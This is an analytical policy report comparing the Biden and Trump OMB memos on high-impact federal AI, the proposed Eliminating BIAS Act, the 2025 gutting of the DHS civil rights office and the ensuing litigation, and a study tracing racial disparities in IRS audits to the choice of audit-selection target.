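If a system does not comply, the agency must safely stop using it. But a chief AI officer can waive any of the seven practices for a particular system after finding in writing that the practice would increase overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". These grounds are the same as under Biden. The officer must reconfirm each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. Agencies can be stricter, and the National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

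The exemption for pilots is new. It lets an agency try high-impact AI on real people without the seven practices if the pilot is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable and, when possible, let people choose whether to take part. The exemption makes some sense because an agency often can't learn how a system works in practice without trying it. But OMB sets no maximum length or number of people, so a "limited" pilot could affect many applicants before anyone has to assess it.

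### What happened to the discrimination duties

Several of Biden's protections survived. Agencies must still record what their data contain about protected classes, where applicable, and civil rights officials still sit on the AI boards of larger agencies. Agencies must also still stop using noncompliant AI.

The Trump rules drop Biden's explicit requirement to compare a model's performance across demographic groups, and his advice to look for stand-ins for protected traits. Agencies no longer have to notify people of adverse AI decisions or offer an opt-out outside pilot programs. The loss of notice also weakens the right to appeal, since a person who doesn't know that software contributed to a decision is unlikely to challenge the software.

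The duty to reduce discrimination is much vaguer in Trump's memo. Biden's memo required agencies to deal with unlawful discrimination, harmful bias and disparities that reduced equity. Trump's requires them to monitor for problems, including possible violations of civil rights law, and to "implement appropriate mitigations". Friedler and Selbst accept that an editor might have cut some of the old language only because the two categories had merged. But they think the weakening was probably deliberate, partly because Trump's memo does not contain the words "equity" or "bias".

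Another edit supports their view. Biden's list of risk factors included AI outputs that "are discriminatory or have a discriminatory effect". In the OMB replacement, the same item covers outputs that "discriminate on the basis of a protected characteristic". The edit removes the reference to effects but saves almost no space.

An agency would still have to test the job-training software and consider its possible impact on civil rights, and a careful reviewer might well compare blind and sighted applicants. But a less careful reviewer could approve the software based only on satisfactory average accuracy, which the Biden memo would not have allowed.

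Friedler and Selbst were nevertheless struck by how much survived. They attribute this partly to the AI in Government Act, which made it impossible to remove civil rights from the memo altogether. This is some evidence for the bill's approach, since requirements written by Congress are harder for a new administration to delete. But the Trump administration also kept the appeals process and the duty to stop using noncompliant AI, seemingly because it found them useful.

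### How agencies met the April 2026 deadline

The new memo gave agencies a year to adopt the seven practices. It also rescinded the Biden memo, so the old practices no longer bound them in the meantime. OMB confirmed the 3 April 2026 deadline in its reporting guidance. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies around that time and reported its findings in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

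Veterans Affairs, which has more high-impact AI than any other agency, had filled in all nine risk-management fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, and had retired four others or moved them back to development. The Labor Department had one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from records, and said it had paused or ended anything that fell short of federal standards.

Results were more uneven at other agencies. NASA said its single high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review and monitoring plan were unfinished. The State Department had retired one use and gave no information about appeals for its other two. The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements. The General Services Administration said it had not needed to end any use for noncompliance, but its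 inventory did not classify uses by risk.

The Departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security had neither answered FedScoop nor published an update. Justice and Homeland Security account for 169 of the government's 445 high-impact uses, or 38 percent. A partial government shutdown had limited Homeland Security's operations for more than 50 days, and the department did revise its inventory in July. Darrell West of Brookings told FedScoop that the shutdown was no excuse, because agencies had known the deadline was coming.

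The earlier Brookings finding that more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information must describe the inventories before Veterans Affairs updated its entries. If it were still true, fewer than 67 uses could have complete entries, even if all 445 were deployed, but Veterans Affairs alone had completed 90. The government's record-keeping has therefore improved since then. It is harder to tell whether the safeguards themselves improved, because most of the fields are multiple-choice and an agency can complete one by reporting that the work is not finished.

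Some agencies avoided the requirements by relabeling their AI tools. The Energy Department reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. These changes look reasonable for general office software, but others are more troubling. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that 175 of those marked as rights- or safety-impacting had kept an equivalent label, while 32 had lost it. Nine of the 32 were Justice Department law enforcement uses. The downgraded uses included software that helps FBI field offices prioritize threats. In more than half of the 32 cases, the stated reason was that the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision.

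Agencies also added the high-impact label to eight uses, so they were not simply removing labels wherever they could. But the ease of relabeling may explain why they have hardly used waivers. The only waiver FedScoop described was for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and the Energy Department had already classed that tool as not high-impact.

OMB is poorly placed to check these decisions. Friedler and Selbst point out that its one technical office could not realistically oversee thousands of systems, which is why both memos leave so much to each agency. The Federation of American Scientists warns that well-funded agencies may manage this while smaller ones struggle, including some whose tools most affect people on low incomes. Canada instead has its agencies fill in a questionnaire that produces a risk score. Higher scores bring stricter requirements, and the government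 publishes the results. US agencies must publish inventory entries, but the memo does not require them to publish full impact assessments.

### The dispute over what counts as bias

The Trump memo's duty to monitor for civil rights violations covers less if the administration reads the law narrowly. In Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy", Trump declared that disparate impact liability "violates our Constitution". Friedler and Selbst report that the administration will no longer recognize disparate impact as a form of discrimination.

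Opponents of disparate impact make a serious argument that liability for unequal results may lead an employer to adjust its decisions by race to even out the numbers, which is itself unequal treatment. On this view, an agency that changes its software because one racial group does badly may be introducing bias instead of removing it.

In September 2026 the 14 state attorneys general replied that an employer can still use a test that produces unequal results if the needs of the job justify it. They also argued that looking at results can expose deliberate discrimination disguised as a neutral rule. They said such protections date back to the New Deal of the 1930s, and that neither the president nor an agency can rewrite a law that Congress has passed.

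The attorneys general are right that an executive order cannot repeal a statute, and Friedler and Selbst also say the administration's position misstates current law. The courts have the final say on whether disparate impact liability is constitutional. But Trump's order can have a large effect without changing any statute, because agencies decide how to examine their own software. An official who accepts the order's view could see the job-training software's unequal results and conclude there is no discrimination to correct. The attorneys general's guidance would not change that official's decision, because it is written for people and organizations in their own states and creates no new obligations.

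The two administrations disagree about promoting equity as well as about legal liability. Biden's memo made chief AI officers responsible for "promoting equity and inclusion" in how their agencies govern AI. By 2025 the Administration for Children and Families, part of Health and Human Services, was using AI to find job descriptions and grants that conflicted with Trump's orders against diversity, equity and inclusion programs, according to FedScoop.

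This is a problem for the Eliminating BIAS Act because the bill doesn't define "bias". Its "effect or tendency" wording would make it hard for an office to justify ignoring unequal results. But the bill doesn't clearly prevent an administration from directing its civil rights offices to treat equity programs as the main source of bias.

### The memos and the bill, duty by duty

The bill would add to the OMB memo. The memo sets rules for agencies to follow before and while they use an AI system, and the bill would create civil rights offices to look for problems and report them to Congress. If the bill passed and a later president removed the memo's testing requirements, the offices would still exist, but they would have fewer test results to examine and no power to order new tests.

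| Duty | Biden memo (M-24-10) | Trump memo (M-25-21) | Eliminating BIAS Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Rights- or safety-impacting AI that agencies use | High-impact AI that agencies use | Algorithms that could have a material effect, including those an agency only funds or regulates |
| Test before use | Yes | Yes, except in pilots | No |
| Compare performance across demographic groups | Yes, for rights-impacting AI | No explicit duty | No |
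| Reduce discrimination | Yes, including harmful bias and disparities that reduce equity | "Appropriate mitigations" | No, but offices report any steps taken |
| Stop using AI that fails the requirements | Yes | Yes | No |
| Notify people of adverse AI decisions | Yes, with exceptions | No | No |
| Offer human review | Where practicable | When appropriate | No |
| Offer an opt-out | Where practicable | Only in pilots, when possible | No |
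| Consult the public | Affected communities, including underserved ones | Users and the public, where appropriate | Offices report on outreach |
| Involve civil rights staff | Seat on the AI board at larger agencies | Seat on the AI board at larger agencies | Civil rights office with technical experts at every covered agency |
| Allow waivers | Yes, by the chief AI officer | Yes, by the chief AI officer | No |
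| Report | To OMB and the public | To OMB and the public | To Congress |
| Who can withdraw the duties | The president | The president | Congress |

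## Homeland Security: a civil rights office required by law, then cut

The Department of Homeland Security already has a civil rights office required by law. Congress created the director's post in 2002 and has since added many duties, including an annual report. In March 2025 the department told all of the office's staff to stop work. This episode is the closest existing test of the bill's main clause, which would rely on a similar legal duty to keep an office running.

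### What the law requires of the office

Much of the detail about the office comes from a lawsuit over its closure. Public Citizen's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) is a brief for the three nonprofit groups that sued, so it argues one side. But it cites the statutes and takes most of its figures from the department's own records and its officials' sworn testimony.

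The Homeland Security Act of 2002 required the new department to have an Officer for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, appointed by the president. The officer reviews allegations that the department's employees have violated people's rights or profiled them by race, ethnicity or religion. Congress expanded the job in 2004 and 2007. The officer must now also:

- investigate complaints, unless the department's inspector general takes them on
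- oversee the department's compliance with civil rights law
- help its agencies write policies that protect civil rights, and review existing policies periodically
- report to Congress every year on complaints and the department's response
- publish that report and inform the public about the office's activities

In 2003 the secretary also put the office in charge of discrimination complaints from the department's employees and of civil rights compliance in programs the department funds.

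The office gives advice that agencies can decline. In 2023, for example, it sent recommendations to Customs and Border Protection (CBP) about migrants whom the agency deported directly from hospitals. CBP adopted some of the recommendations the following year.

The law also gives the office a protection that the bill doesn't provide. The secretary may merge or close parts of the department, but may not use that power to abolish an office or function that a statute established. Even for units without this protection, the secretary must explain the merger or closure to congressional committees 60 days in advance.

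### How it worked before the cuts

Most of the office's influence came from investigating complaints. In March 2024 a human rights group complained that guards at the Winn detention center in Louisiana had pepper-sprayed about 200 people in retaliation for a hunger strike. The office asked Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) for documents and video, and that September it opened an on-site investigation. The office sent some other complaints to the agencies themselves, which had to report their findings back to it for review.

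In fiscal year 2023, the office reported 653 recommendations, informal resolutions and pieces of informal advice. Its contract medical experts, who joined its inspections, made 288 recommendations that year.

The office also handled complaints about AI. Public Citizen's *Combined Reply in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) mentions air travelers who sought help over the Transportation Security Administration's use of facial recognition. A general duty to investigate civil rights complaints can evidently cover a new technology without naming it. But an office with that duty may have no one who can test whether a face-matching system makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. The bill's technical experts could do that testing.

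### The layoffs of March 2025

On 6 March 2025 the department asked the government's personnel office to approve steps toward laying off the civil rights office's whole staff, along with the staff of two other watchdogs. The Citizenship and Immigration Services Ombudsman helps people who have problems with their immigration applications. The Immigration Detention Ombudsman inspected detention centers and took complaints from people held there. The department wrote that the three offices' functions "do not advance the national security mission of DHS".

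Secretary Kristi Noem approved the layoffs on 20 March. The memo she received came with a list of the offices' statutory duties. The next day 309 employees, 147 of them in the civil rights office, got notices of the "dissolution" of their offices and had to stop work at once. The civil rights office had 778 complaints pending, and the department had no plan for continuing the office's work.

Tricia McLaughlin, the department's spokeswoman, gave the reasons more bluntly, calling the offices "internal adversaries" that had "obstructed immigration enforcement by adding bureaucratic hurdles". Congress made the protection of civil rights part of the department's mission in 2002, and an agency head can't repeal that, though an elected administration may reasonably care about the time oversight takes. The offices required by the bill could draw the same complaint, because an office that told ICE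 its face-matching app was unreliable would also slow enforcement.

The layoffs also fitted poorly with the presidential order the department cited, Executive Order 14210, which told agencies to prioritize cutting offices whose functions no statute requires. Ronald Sartini, the official who studied the three offices after Noem had approved the layoffs, concluded that all of them had been performing functions required by law. According to Public Citizen, no other office in the 200,000-employee department went through such layoffs.

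### The lawsuit

Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights, the Southern Border Communities Coalition and the Urban Justice Center sued on 24 April 2025. They argued that the department had no authority to dissolve offices Congress had created, and asked the court to restore the offices' work.

The department backed down before the judge ruled. On 22 May Troup Hemenway, a senior aide whom it had just named acting head of the civil rights office, declared that all three offices would stay open with far fewer people. According to a timeline in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported*, he planned to staff the civil rights office with a head, 20 full-time employees and one person to write reports. Those 22 people would be 15 percent of the former staff. Public Citizen says the plan was for 23 employees plus contractors.

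The next day Judge Ana Reyes refused to issue a temporary restraining order that would have stopped the layoffs on the day they were due to take effect. Public Citizen's *Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights v. DHS* reports that she ordered the department to post notices saying that the offices remained open and would continue to perform their statutory functions. The department posted them that evening.

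On 11 July the court denied a preliminary injunction (a longer-lasting emergency order) as moot, meaning it saw no live dispute left for the order to settle. The department's promise to keep the offices seems to have been enough for the court, even though the civil rights office had not yet gained any new employees.

The plaintiffs asked the court to reconsider in August. In January 2026 they also moved for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The court refused to reconsider on 27 March 2026. That is the latest ruling listed in *Challenging the Department of Homeland Security's Abolishment of Three Key Civil Rights*, a case page by Democracy Forward, another group representing the plaintiffs. The page lists no decision on summary judgment.

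Much of the argument is about whether the court can hear the case. The department disputes that the plaintiffs have suffered an injury a court can remedy. It also says disputes over layoffs belong before the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears cases brought by federal employees. The plaintiffs answer that they aren't employees and don't mind whether the department rehires the old staff or hires new people, as long as someone does the office's work.

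The department's third objection is that courts review specific decisions by an agency, not its general performance. The plaintiffs say that they are challenging only one decision, the dissolution of 21 March, and that the unanswered complaints resulted from it. If the department wins on injury alone, the court won't decide whether the layoffs were legal.

### How many people are left

The civil rights office's first two new full-time employees, both investigators, started on 11 August 2025. It had hired no others by 5 December. Hemenway still had his other job, and Sartini was acting deputy while running one ombudsman's office and helping to run the other.

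According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, the Guardian found from court records in March 2026 that about 40 people were working in the office, down from 147 full-time employees in January 2025. The newspaper had counted nine the previous November. These figures probably measure different things. Public Citizen says the office still has contractors, and that the department's staffing estimate includes twice as many consulting lawyers from its general counsel's office as full-time civil rights employees.

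The general counsel's office wrote most of the 177 final decisions on employees' discrimination complaints that the civil rights office issued after the layoffs. The general counsel's lawyers are a poor substitute for independent staff because they also defend the department if an employee appeals.

Sartini blamed part of the delay on a surge of new ICE agents, which was using up the capacity for security vetting. Officials gave money as the main reason for the small number of hires. In May 2025 the department proposed cutting the office's budget from $48.4 million to $4.9 million for the 2026 fiscal year. Hemenway testified that the reduced budget would pay for only four full-time employees, so hiring more "wouldn't be prudent".

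The department limited hiring to fit a cut in its own proposed budget, which Congress had not adopted. Congress was keeping the department at 2024 funding levels through a series of stopgap laws, and the department could also move money between its offices.

### Testing the department's defense

The department said in its notices that the offices would continue to perform their statutory functions. According to its opponents, the department denies in court that it ever dissolved the offices and describes the events of March 2025 as layoffs followed by a "realignment" that put required duties ahead of optional work. By their account, it also argues that hiring takes time and that no statute sets how many staff the offices must have, how many complaints they must review or how they must review a policy.

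The department is right that the law sets no numbers. The plaintiffs accept that it may have discretion over how thoroughly to review policies and how many recommendations to make, but they argue that it can't choose to do none of this work. The department also weakened its own claim by admitting that the three offices were performing only "some" of their statutory functions in early December 2025.

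| Work of the civil rights office | Before the layoffs | After the layoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints it investigated directly | About 20% | 183 of 5,989, or 3%, by 12 December 2025 |
| Complaints it closed | 310 from 20 January to 21 March 2025 | 1 from 21 March to 13 August 2025 |
| Advice to the department's agencies | 653 recommendations, informal resolutions and pieces of advice in fiscal 2023 | 1 draft recommendation memo by 12 December 2025 |
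| Annual report to Congress | 129 pages for fiscal 2023 | 17 pages for fiscal 2024, issued in January 2026 |
| Ways to complain | Online, by email or by post, with support for 10 languages | Online and in English only |

The plaintiffs' later brief gives an investigation rate of 4.2 percent instead of 3 percent. The difference comes from 70 complaints of disability discrimination, which the office handles under a separate law. Both rates are steep drops from 20 percent, at which the office would have opened about 1,200 investigations.

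The comparison of advice is less fair to the department, because the 653 items include informal advice while the later figure counts only written recommendations. But informal work hadn't replaced the missing memos. When asked about policy reviews, Sartini could recall only "minor edits to a few" documents.

The plaintiffs' January brief also goes too far in saying that the office refers most complaints to other parts of the department. By its own count, there were only 371 referrals. About nine in ten complaints had led to neither an investigation nor a referral. Many may not have warranted either, since the old office also declined to investigate most complaints. But the office now closes complaints automatically if the person concerned is no longer in US custody, however serious the allegation.

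Referrals have also become weaker, because ICE and CBP no longer have to report back when they investigate complaints about themselves. The plaintiffs accept that passing urgent medical cases straight to the agency makes sense, but doing so for other cases removes the independent check. In December 2025, someone in CBP's misconduct office who had lost touch with their contacts at the civil rights office asked a migrant shelter for help reaching it.

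For AI, the loss of policy work may matter more than the fall in investigations, because an agency decides to adopt a tool such as Mobile Fortify, ICE's face-matching app, before anyone can complain about it. The civil rights office has hired no dedicated policy staff since the layoffs. Two investigators with part-time leaders could hardly examine the department's 55 high-impact uses of AI, and a seat on the department's AI board is of little use if the office's staff don't have time to read the board's papers.

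### The detention ombudsman loses its funding

The Office of the Immigration Detention Ombudsman lasted just over a year after the layoffs. Congress had created it in a December 2019 spending law and required it to be independent of the department's agencies and officers. Its duties included unannounced inspections and an accessible complaint process.

The ombudsman had case managers in more than 100 detention centers, and most detained people complained to them in person. The office received 12,664 complaints in 2023. From the March 2025 layoffs to mid-December, it received only 280, an annual rate about 97 percent lower. Conditions hadn't obviously improved, and the number of people in detention had risen by more than 25,000. Sartini attributed the fall to the absence of the case managers.

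The department had asked Congress for no money for the ombudsman in 2026. On 4 May 2026, HuffPost reported an internal email announcing that the office would close. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, the email attributed the closure to a lack of funding in the appropriations bill that had ended a government shutdown. The statute creating the office stayed in force, and the new spending bill did not order the closure or stop the department from using other money to keep the office open.

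The offices required by the Eliminating BIAS Act could also close without Congress voting to repeal the law. An agency could request no money for its office, receive none, and then say it has no money to run it. The bill's authorization of "such sums as may be necessary" would not prevent this. A stated dollar amount would at least give supporters a figure to demand each year.

The civil rights office shows that an appropriation isn't enough either. Congress kept funding the office at the old level, but the department hired only two full-time employees for it. The bill's offices would need both yearly funding and an agency head willing to spend it on them.

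### Civil rights offices at other agencies

The Education Department's Office for Civil Rights was much larger and lost a smaller share of its staff. It had 560 employees before the March 2025 cuts, according to Education Week (2025), and the plan was to lay off nearly half of them.

A group that represents victims of sexual assault sued, along with the parents of two students whose discrimination cases were under investigation. They did better in court than the Homeland Security plaintiffs, at least at first. In June 2025 Judge Myong Joun ordered the Education Department to stop the layoffs at its civil rights office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Education Department Ordered to Undo Civil Rights Cuts* (2025). But in a separate case about the department's mass layoffs, the Supreme Court suspended a lower court's order at the government's request.

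The Social Security Administration closed its civil rights office entirely. Staffing at the EEOC fell to its lowest level in more than 40 years, according to the Human Rights Watch report *Remedies Abandoned* (Walk, 2026).

The Justice Department's Community Relations Service is a closer legal parallel to the Homeland Security office. Congress created it in the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to help calm local disputes. The department planned to close all the service's offices by the end of the 2025 fiscal year and included no money for it in the 2026 budget. In October 2025 a federal judge let the cuts continue without finally deciding whether they were legal, according to JURIST's *US federal judge allows Trump administration to continue with near-elimination of Community* (2025). Here too, the fact that Congress had created the service by law did not persuade the judge to block the cuts before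 a final ruling.

### Which of the bill's words would have helped

The bill's requirement that an agency "have" a civil rights office would have added little at Homeland Security, because the department already had a more detailed duty and now says it has an office. The requirement that the office employ "experts and technologists" is more useful, since the department argues that staffing levels are up to the agency, and the 2002 law provides for an officer. An office with no employees would clearly violate this requirement, so the bill would have made the gap from May to August 2025 harder to defend. The two investigators hired in August would not have been enough unless one was also a technologist.

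But the bill would not have prevented a cut from 147 people to a handful, since three or four specialists might satisfy it. Hemenway thought his proposed budget would support about that many. A minimum number of full-time technical staff, perhaps rising with the number of covered algorithms, would be much harder to evade, because a court can count employees more easily than it can decide whether an office reviews policies thoroughly enough.

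The bill also has no equivalent of the rule against abolishing offices that Congress created. That rule didn't stop the layoffs, and the department argues that it doesn't apply because the layoffs relied on different laws. Still, it gives the plaintiffs a specific prohibition to cite in court. The bill could include a similar rule that explicitly covers layoffs and stop-work orders, and could require agencies to notify Congress before any large staff cut.

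The bill's reporting clause, which covers mitigation and outreach, might have exposed part of the problem, because an office that had done neither would have to admit it or say very little. The plaintiffs say the department's 17-page report is mostly statutory text and charts, with almost nothing on inspections or policy advice. But Homeland Security's office must already report every year and publish the report, which is more than the bill would require.

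Outside groups would also have a weaker basis for suing if an agency closed an office created by the bill. The Homeland Security plaintiffs say the layoffs injured them because they had used the offices to help their clients and now have to spend more on litigation and visits to detention centers. One also says it lost a grant. The bill's offices would not have to take complaints from the public, so a disability group worried about the job-training software might have met the office only once, during its outreach. The group would then have trouble showing a court that the closure had injured it. Requiring each office to accept and answer complaints about algorithms would help such groups and give the office evidence for its reports.

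## The IRS: racial disparity in choosing tax returns to audit

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not collect data on taxpayers' race, and its software does not use race to choose returns for audit. Yet in 2014 the IRS audited Black taxpayers at roughly three to five times the rate of other taxpayers. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimated the gap from names and addresses, and traced much of it to the IRS's choice of which errors to look for. Many agencies have no race data, so the bill's civil rights offices would often need methods like these.

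Outsiders could not have done this study alone, because tax returns and the details of how the IRS selects them for audit are confidential. According to Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2023), the opportunity came when President Biden ordered agencies to assess how their programs affected racial equity. Treasury economists then worked with a Stanford team, which analyzed anonymized returns. Two of the study's eight authors worked for the IRS or the Treasury.

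### How the IRS picked the returns

The earned income tax credit supports low- and middle-income workers. It is refundable, so if the credit is larger than the tax a worker owes, the government pays the difference. In 2014 the maximum credit ranged from $496 for a worker without children to $6,143 for one with three or more. To claim a child, a taxpayer must be the child's parent, grandparent, aunt or other listed relative and live with the child for more than half the year.

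These rules are easy to break by accident, and about a quarter of the money is paid improperly. In 1997 House Republicans and the Clinton administration agreed to preserve the credit's funding in return for tougher enforcement. About 19 percent of taxpayers claimed the credit in 2014, but in recent years their returns have accounted for 40 percent or more of individual audits.

The IRS conducts nearly all audits of these claimants by mail. In about two-thirds of cases, it holds back the refund until the audit ends. It generally rejects the claim if the taxpayer doesn't reply.

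About three-quarters of the audited claims in 2014 came from an automated system called the Dependent Database. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by Congress's auditor, describes how it worked:

1. **Matching.** The system compared each return with a federal registry of custody and child support orders, and with Social Security records that link children to their birth parents.
2. **Flagging.** A set of rules flagged possible errors, such as a child whose records contradicted the return.
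3. **Scoring.** A machine-learning model built from past audit results gave each flagged return a risk score.
4. **Ranking.** The IRS audited returns from the highest score downward until it had filled its planned workload.

### Estimating race from a name and an address

Elzayn and colleagues estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black with a method called Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding. It uses public data on how common a first name and a surname are in each racial group, and on who lives in each neighborhood. The neighborhoods are census areas of about 600 to 3,000 people. The formula is:

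$$P(B \mid f,s,g)=\frac{P(f \mid B)\,P(s \mid B)\,P(g \mid B)\,P(B)}{P(f \mid B)\,P(s \mid B)\,P(g \mid B)\,P(B)+P(f \mid N)\,P(s \mid N)\,P(g \mid N)\,P(N)}$$

Here *f* is the first name, *s* the surname and *g* the neighborhood, while *B* means Black and *N* means not Black.

In an invented example, 12 percent of taxpayers are Black. One woman's first name is four times as common among Black people as among others, and her surname is three times as common. Black taxpayers are twice as likely as others to live in her neighborhood. The weight for her being Black is 4 × 3 × 2 × 0.12 = 2.88, and the weight for her not being Black is 0.88. Her estimated probability of being Black is therefore 2.88 ÷ 3.76, or about 77 percent.

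The formula assumes that names and neighborhoods are unrelated among people of the same race, which the researchers concede is probably false. They tested the estimates on about 2.5 million taxpayers whom Treasury economists had matched to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race. The estimates were reasonably accurate. The main results were largely unchanged when the researchers used neighborhoods alone, which avoids the assumption.

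### Why two estimates bracket the true gap

The paper then turns these probabilities into audit rates for each group in two ways. The *probabilistic* estimate splits each person between the groups, so the woman above counts as 0.77 of a Black taxpayer and 0.23 of a non-Black one. The *linear* estimate fits a straight line to the audit rates of people with different probabilities of being Black, then compares the rates on that line at 0 and 100 percent.

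Another invented example, with 2,000 taxpayers, shows why the true gap can lie between the two.

| Estimated probability of being Black | Black taxpayers | Audits of Black taxpayers | Other taxpayers | Audits of other taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 800 | 40 | 200 | 4 |
| 20% | 200 | 8 | 800 | 8 |

The IRS audits 4.8 percent of the Black taxpayers and 1.2 percent of the others, a gap of 3.6 percentage points. A researcher without race data sees only the overall audit rate in each row, which is 44 per 1,000 people in the top row and 16 per 1,000 in the bottom row.

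The probabilistic estimate of the audit rate is 3.84 percent for Black taxpayers (0.8 × 4.4 + 0.2 × 1.6) and 2.16 percent for others. This gap of 1.68 percentage points is too small because the method assigns Black taxpayers only 80 percent of the 44 audits in the top row, when they actually had 40 of them, or 91 percent.

The audit rate rises by 2.8 points as the probability rises from 20 to 80 percent, so the linear estimate is a rise of 4.67 points from 0 to 100 percent. This estimate is too large because it attributes the whole difference between the rows to race. People in the top row face more audits than people of the same race in the bottom row, perhaps because their neighborhoods are poorer.

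In general, if *D* is the true gap, the probabilistic estimate (*Dp*) and the linear estimate (*Dl*) approach these values in a large sample:

$$D_p=D-\frac{E[\mathrm{Cov}(Y,B \mid b)]}{\mathrm{Var}(B)} \qquad D_l=D+\frac{E[\mathrm{Cov}(Y,b \mid B)]}{\mathrm{Var}(b)}$$

*Y* records whether the IRS audited someone, *B* whether the person is Black, and *b* the estimated probability that the person is Black. The true gap lies between the estimates if two conditions hold on average: Black taxpayers are audited more than others with the same estimated probability, and people with higher estimated probabilities are audited more than others of the same race. Both conditions held in the North Carolina data, for taxpayers as a whole and for those who claimed the credit. The researchers could not confirm the second condition for people who did not claim the credit, so the upper estimate for that group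 is less certain.

### What the study found

The main sample contained about 148 million returns for 2014 and 780,627 ordinary audits. The probabilistic estimate gave an audit rate of 1.24 percent for Black taxpayers and 0.43 percent for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The linear estimate gave a gap of 1.34 percentage points. By these estimates, Black taxpayers faced audits at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

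Most of the gap, 70 to 73 percent, came from unequal audit rates among people who claimed the credit. Black claimants were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely as other claimants to be audited. About a fifth of the gap arose because Black taxpayers claim the credit more often than others. The remaining 7 to 8 percent came from people who did not claim the credit.

An earlier version of the study put the claimants' share at 78 percent, the figure that GAO and the Congressional Research Service's *Distribution of IRS Audits by Income and Race* quote. These shares depend heavily on how the gap is divided, and other reasonable methods attribute anywhere from 32 to 83 percent of it to unequal audit rates among claimants.

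The evidence for the gap itself is stronger. Elzayn and colleagues found similar results for 2010, 2012, 2016 and 2018. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Research finds algorithms, unscrupulous preparers behind audit bias*, later IRS research replicated the gap and found it fairly stable over time. Tom Hertz, who presented that research, co-authored the original study, so the replication was not fully independent. But Elzayn and colleagues cite a separate working paper that found a gap among residents of some tax-subsidized apartments.

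### What the IRS chose to look for

Deliberate unequal treatment by race is unlikely to explain the disparity, because the selection was largely automated and race was not an input. Black claimants tended to underreport more tax than other claimants, but the IRS audited Black claimants more often even among people who had underreported similar amounts.

To look for another cause, the researchers needed returns whose true errors they knew. They used audits that the IRS conducts for research, which check a random sample of returns almost line by line, rather than ordinary audits, for which the IRS picks returns on suspicion. They took the credit's claimants from 71,878 of these research audits and simulated different ways of choosing 1.45 percent of them for audit, the actual audit rate for claimants in 2014.

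They compared two targets, or quantities used to rank returns: total underreported tax from any source, and the amount of refundable credits a taxpayer wrongly claimed. For each target, they ranked returns once by the true amount, which no agency could know in advance, and once by a machine-learning prediction of it.

| How returns are chosen | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Average underreported tax per return |
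|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | – |
| Wrongly claimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Wrongly claimed credits, true amount | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Total underreported tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Total underreported tax, true amount | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

Changing the target reversed the gap because it changed which returns the software ranked highest. For example, one taxpayer might claim a nephew who lived with her for only five months, and so receive $4,000 too much in credits. Another might hide $60,000 of business income, which brings him a $3,000 credit he doesn't qualify for and saves him $12,000 in other taxes. Software that looks for wrongly claimed credits ranks the aunt first, because her $4,000 is more than his $3,000. If it looks for all underreported tax, it ranks the business owner first, because his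 total is $15,000.

These errors are more common among Black claimants. By the probabilistic estimate, audits disallowed at least one child on 26.6 percent of Black claimants' returns and 16.3 percent of other claimants' returns. The paper suggests that differences in marriage rates are one reason, since someone who lives with an unmarried partner generally can't claim the partner's child, even if they help support the child. By contrast, the largest amounts of hidden business income were disproportionately on non-Black claimants' returns.

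The IRS's formula is secret, so the simulation is only indirect evidence of how the agency chose returns. The evidence is still fairly strong, because government documents describe the Dependent Database as a tool for finding people who don't qualify for refundable credits, and the simulation with that target produced almost the same gap as the real audits. A health care algorithm that predicted spending instead of illness had a similar problem.

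The target explains only part of the gap. Ranking returns by the true amount of wrongly claimed credits produced a gap of 1.08 points, compared with the actual gap of 1.96. Prediction errors probably account for some of the difference. Birth records for children claimed by Black taxpayers more often lack information about the father, which makes it harder for the software to confirm that a claim is valid.

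GAO identified another possible cause in how the IRS judged success. The IRS mainly used the "no-change rate", the share of audits that leave a return as the taxpayer filed it, and considered a lower rate better. But when a taxpayer did not answer the audit letters, the IRS usually counted the audit as a change. These cases made up 25 to 36 percent of the database's audits from 2017 to 2022, and the agency's own research found that Black taxpayers were less likely to respond. The software could therefore have looked accurate partly because it picked people who don't answer letters. IRS officials replied that nonresponse inflated estimates of errors by similar amounts for Black and other taxpayers.

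### What a different target would cost

An audit of a claimant with substantial business income costs the IRS $369.70 on average, compared with $23.09 for other claimants. Selecting returns by total underreported tax would raise the share of audits that target claimants with substantial business income from 3 to 93 percent, which implies that the average cost per audit would rise from $33 to about $345.

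The switch would still pay for itself. In the simulations based on predictions, the average audit found about $4,200 more in underreported tax and cost about $310 more. The IRS might not collect all of that tax, because of appeals and unpaid bills. It would also need more experienced auditors, so it would probably have to audit fewer claimants in the short term.

Fewer audits of credit claims could let more improper payments through, and the study did not measure how much audits deter false claims. The IRS estimated that 42 to 49 percent of returns claiming the credit from 2006 to 2008 did so incorrectly, according to the Congressional Research Service. The IRS must also report to OMB on its plans to reduce improper payments. A cheaper option would be to change the target but keep the share of business cases the same. In the simulations, this still narrowed the gap, but by less.

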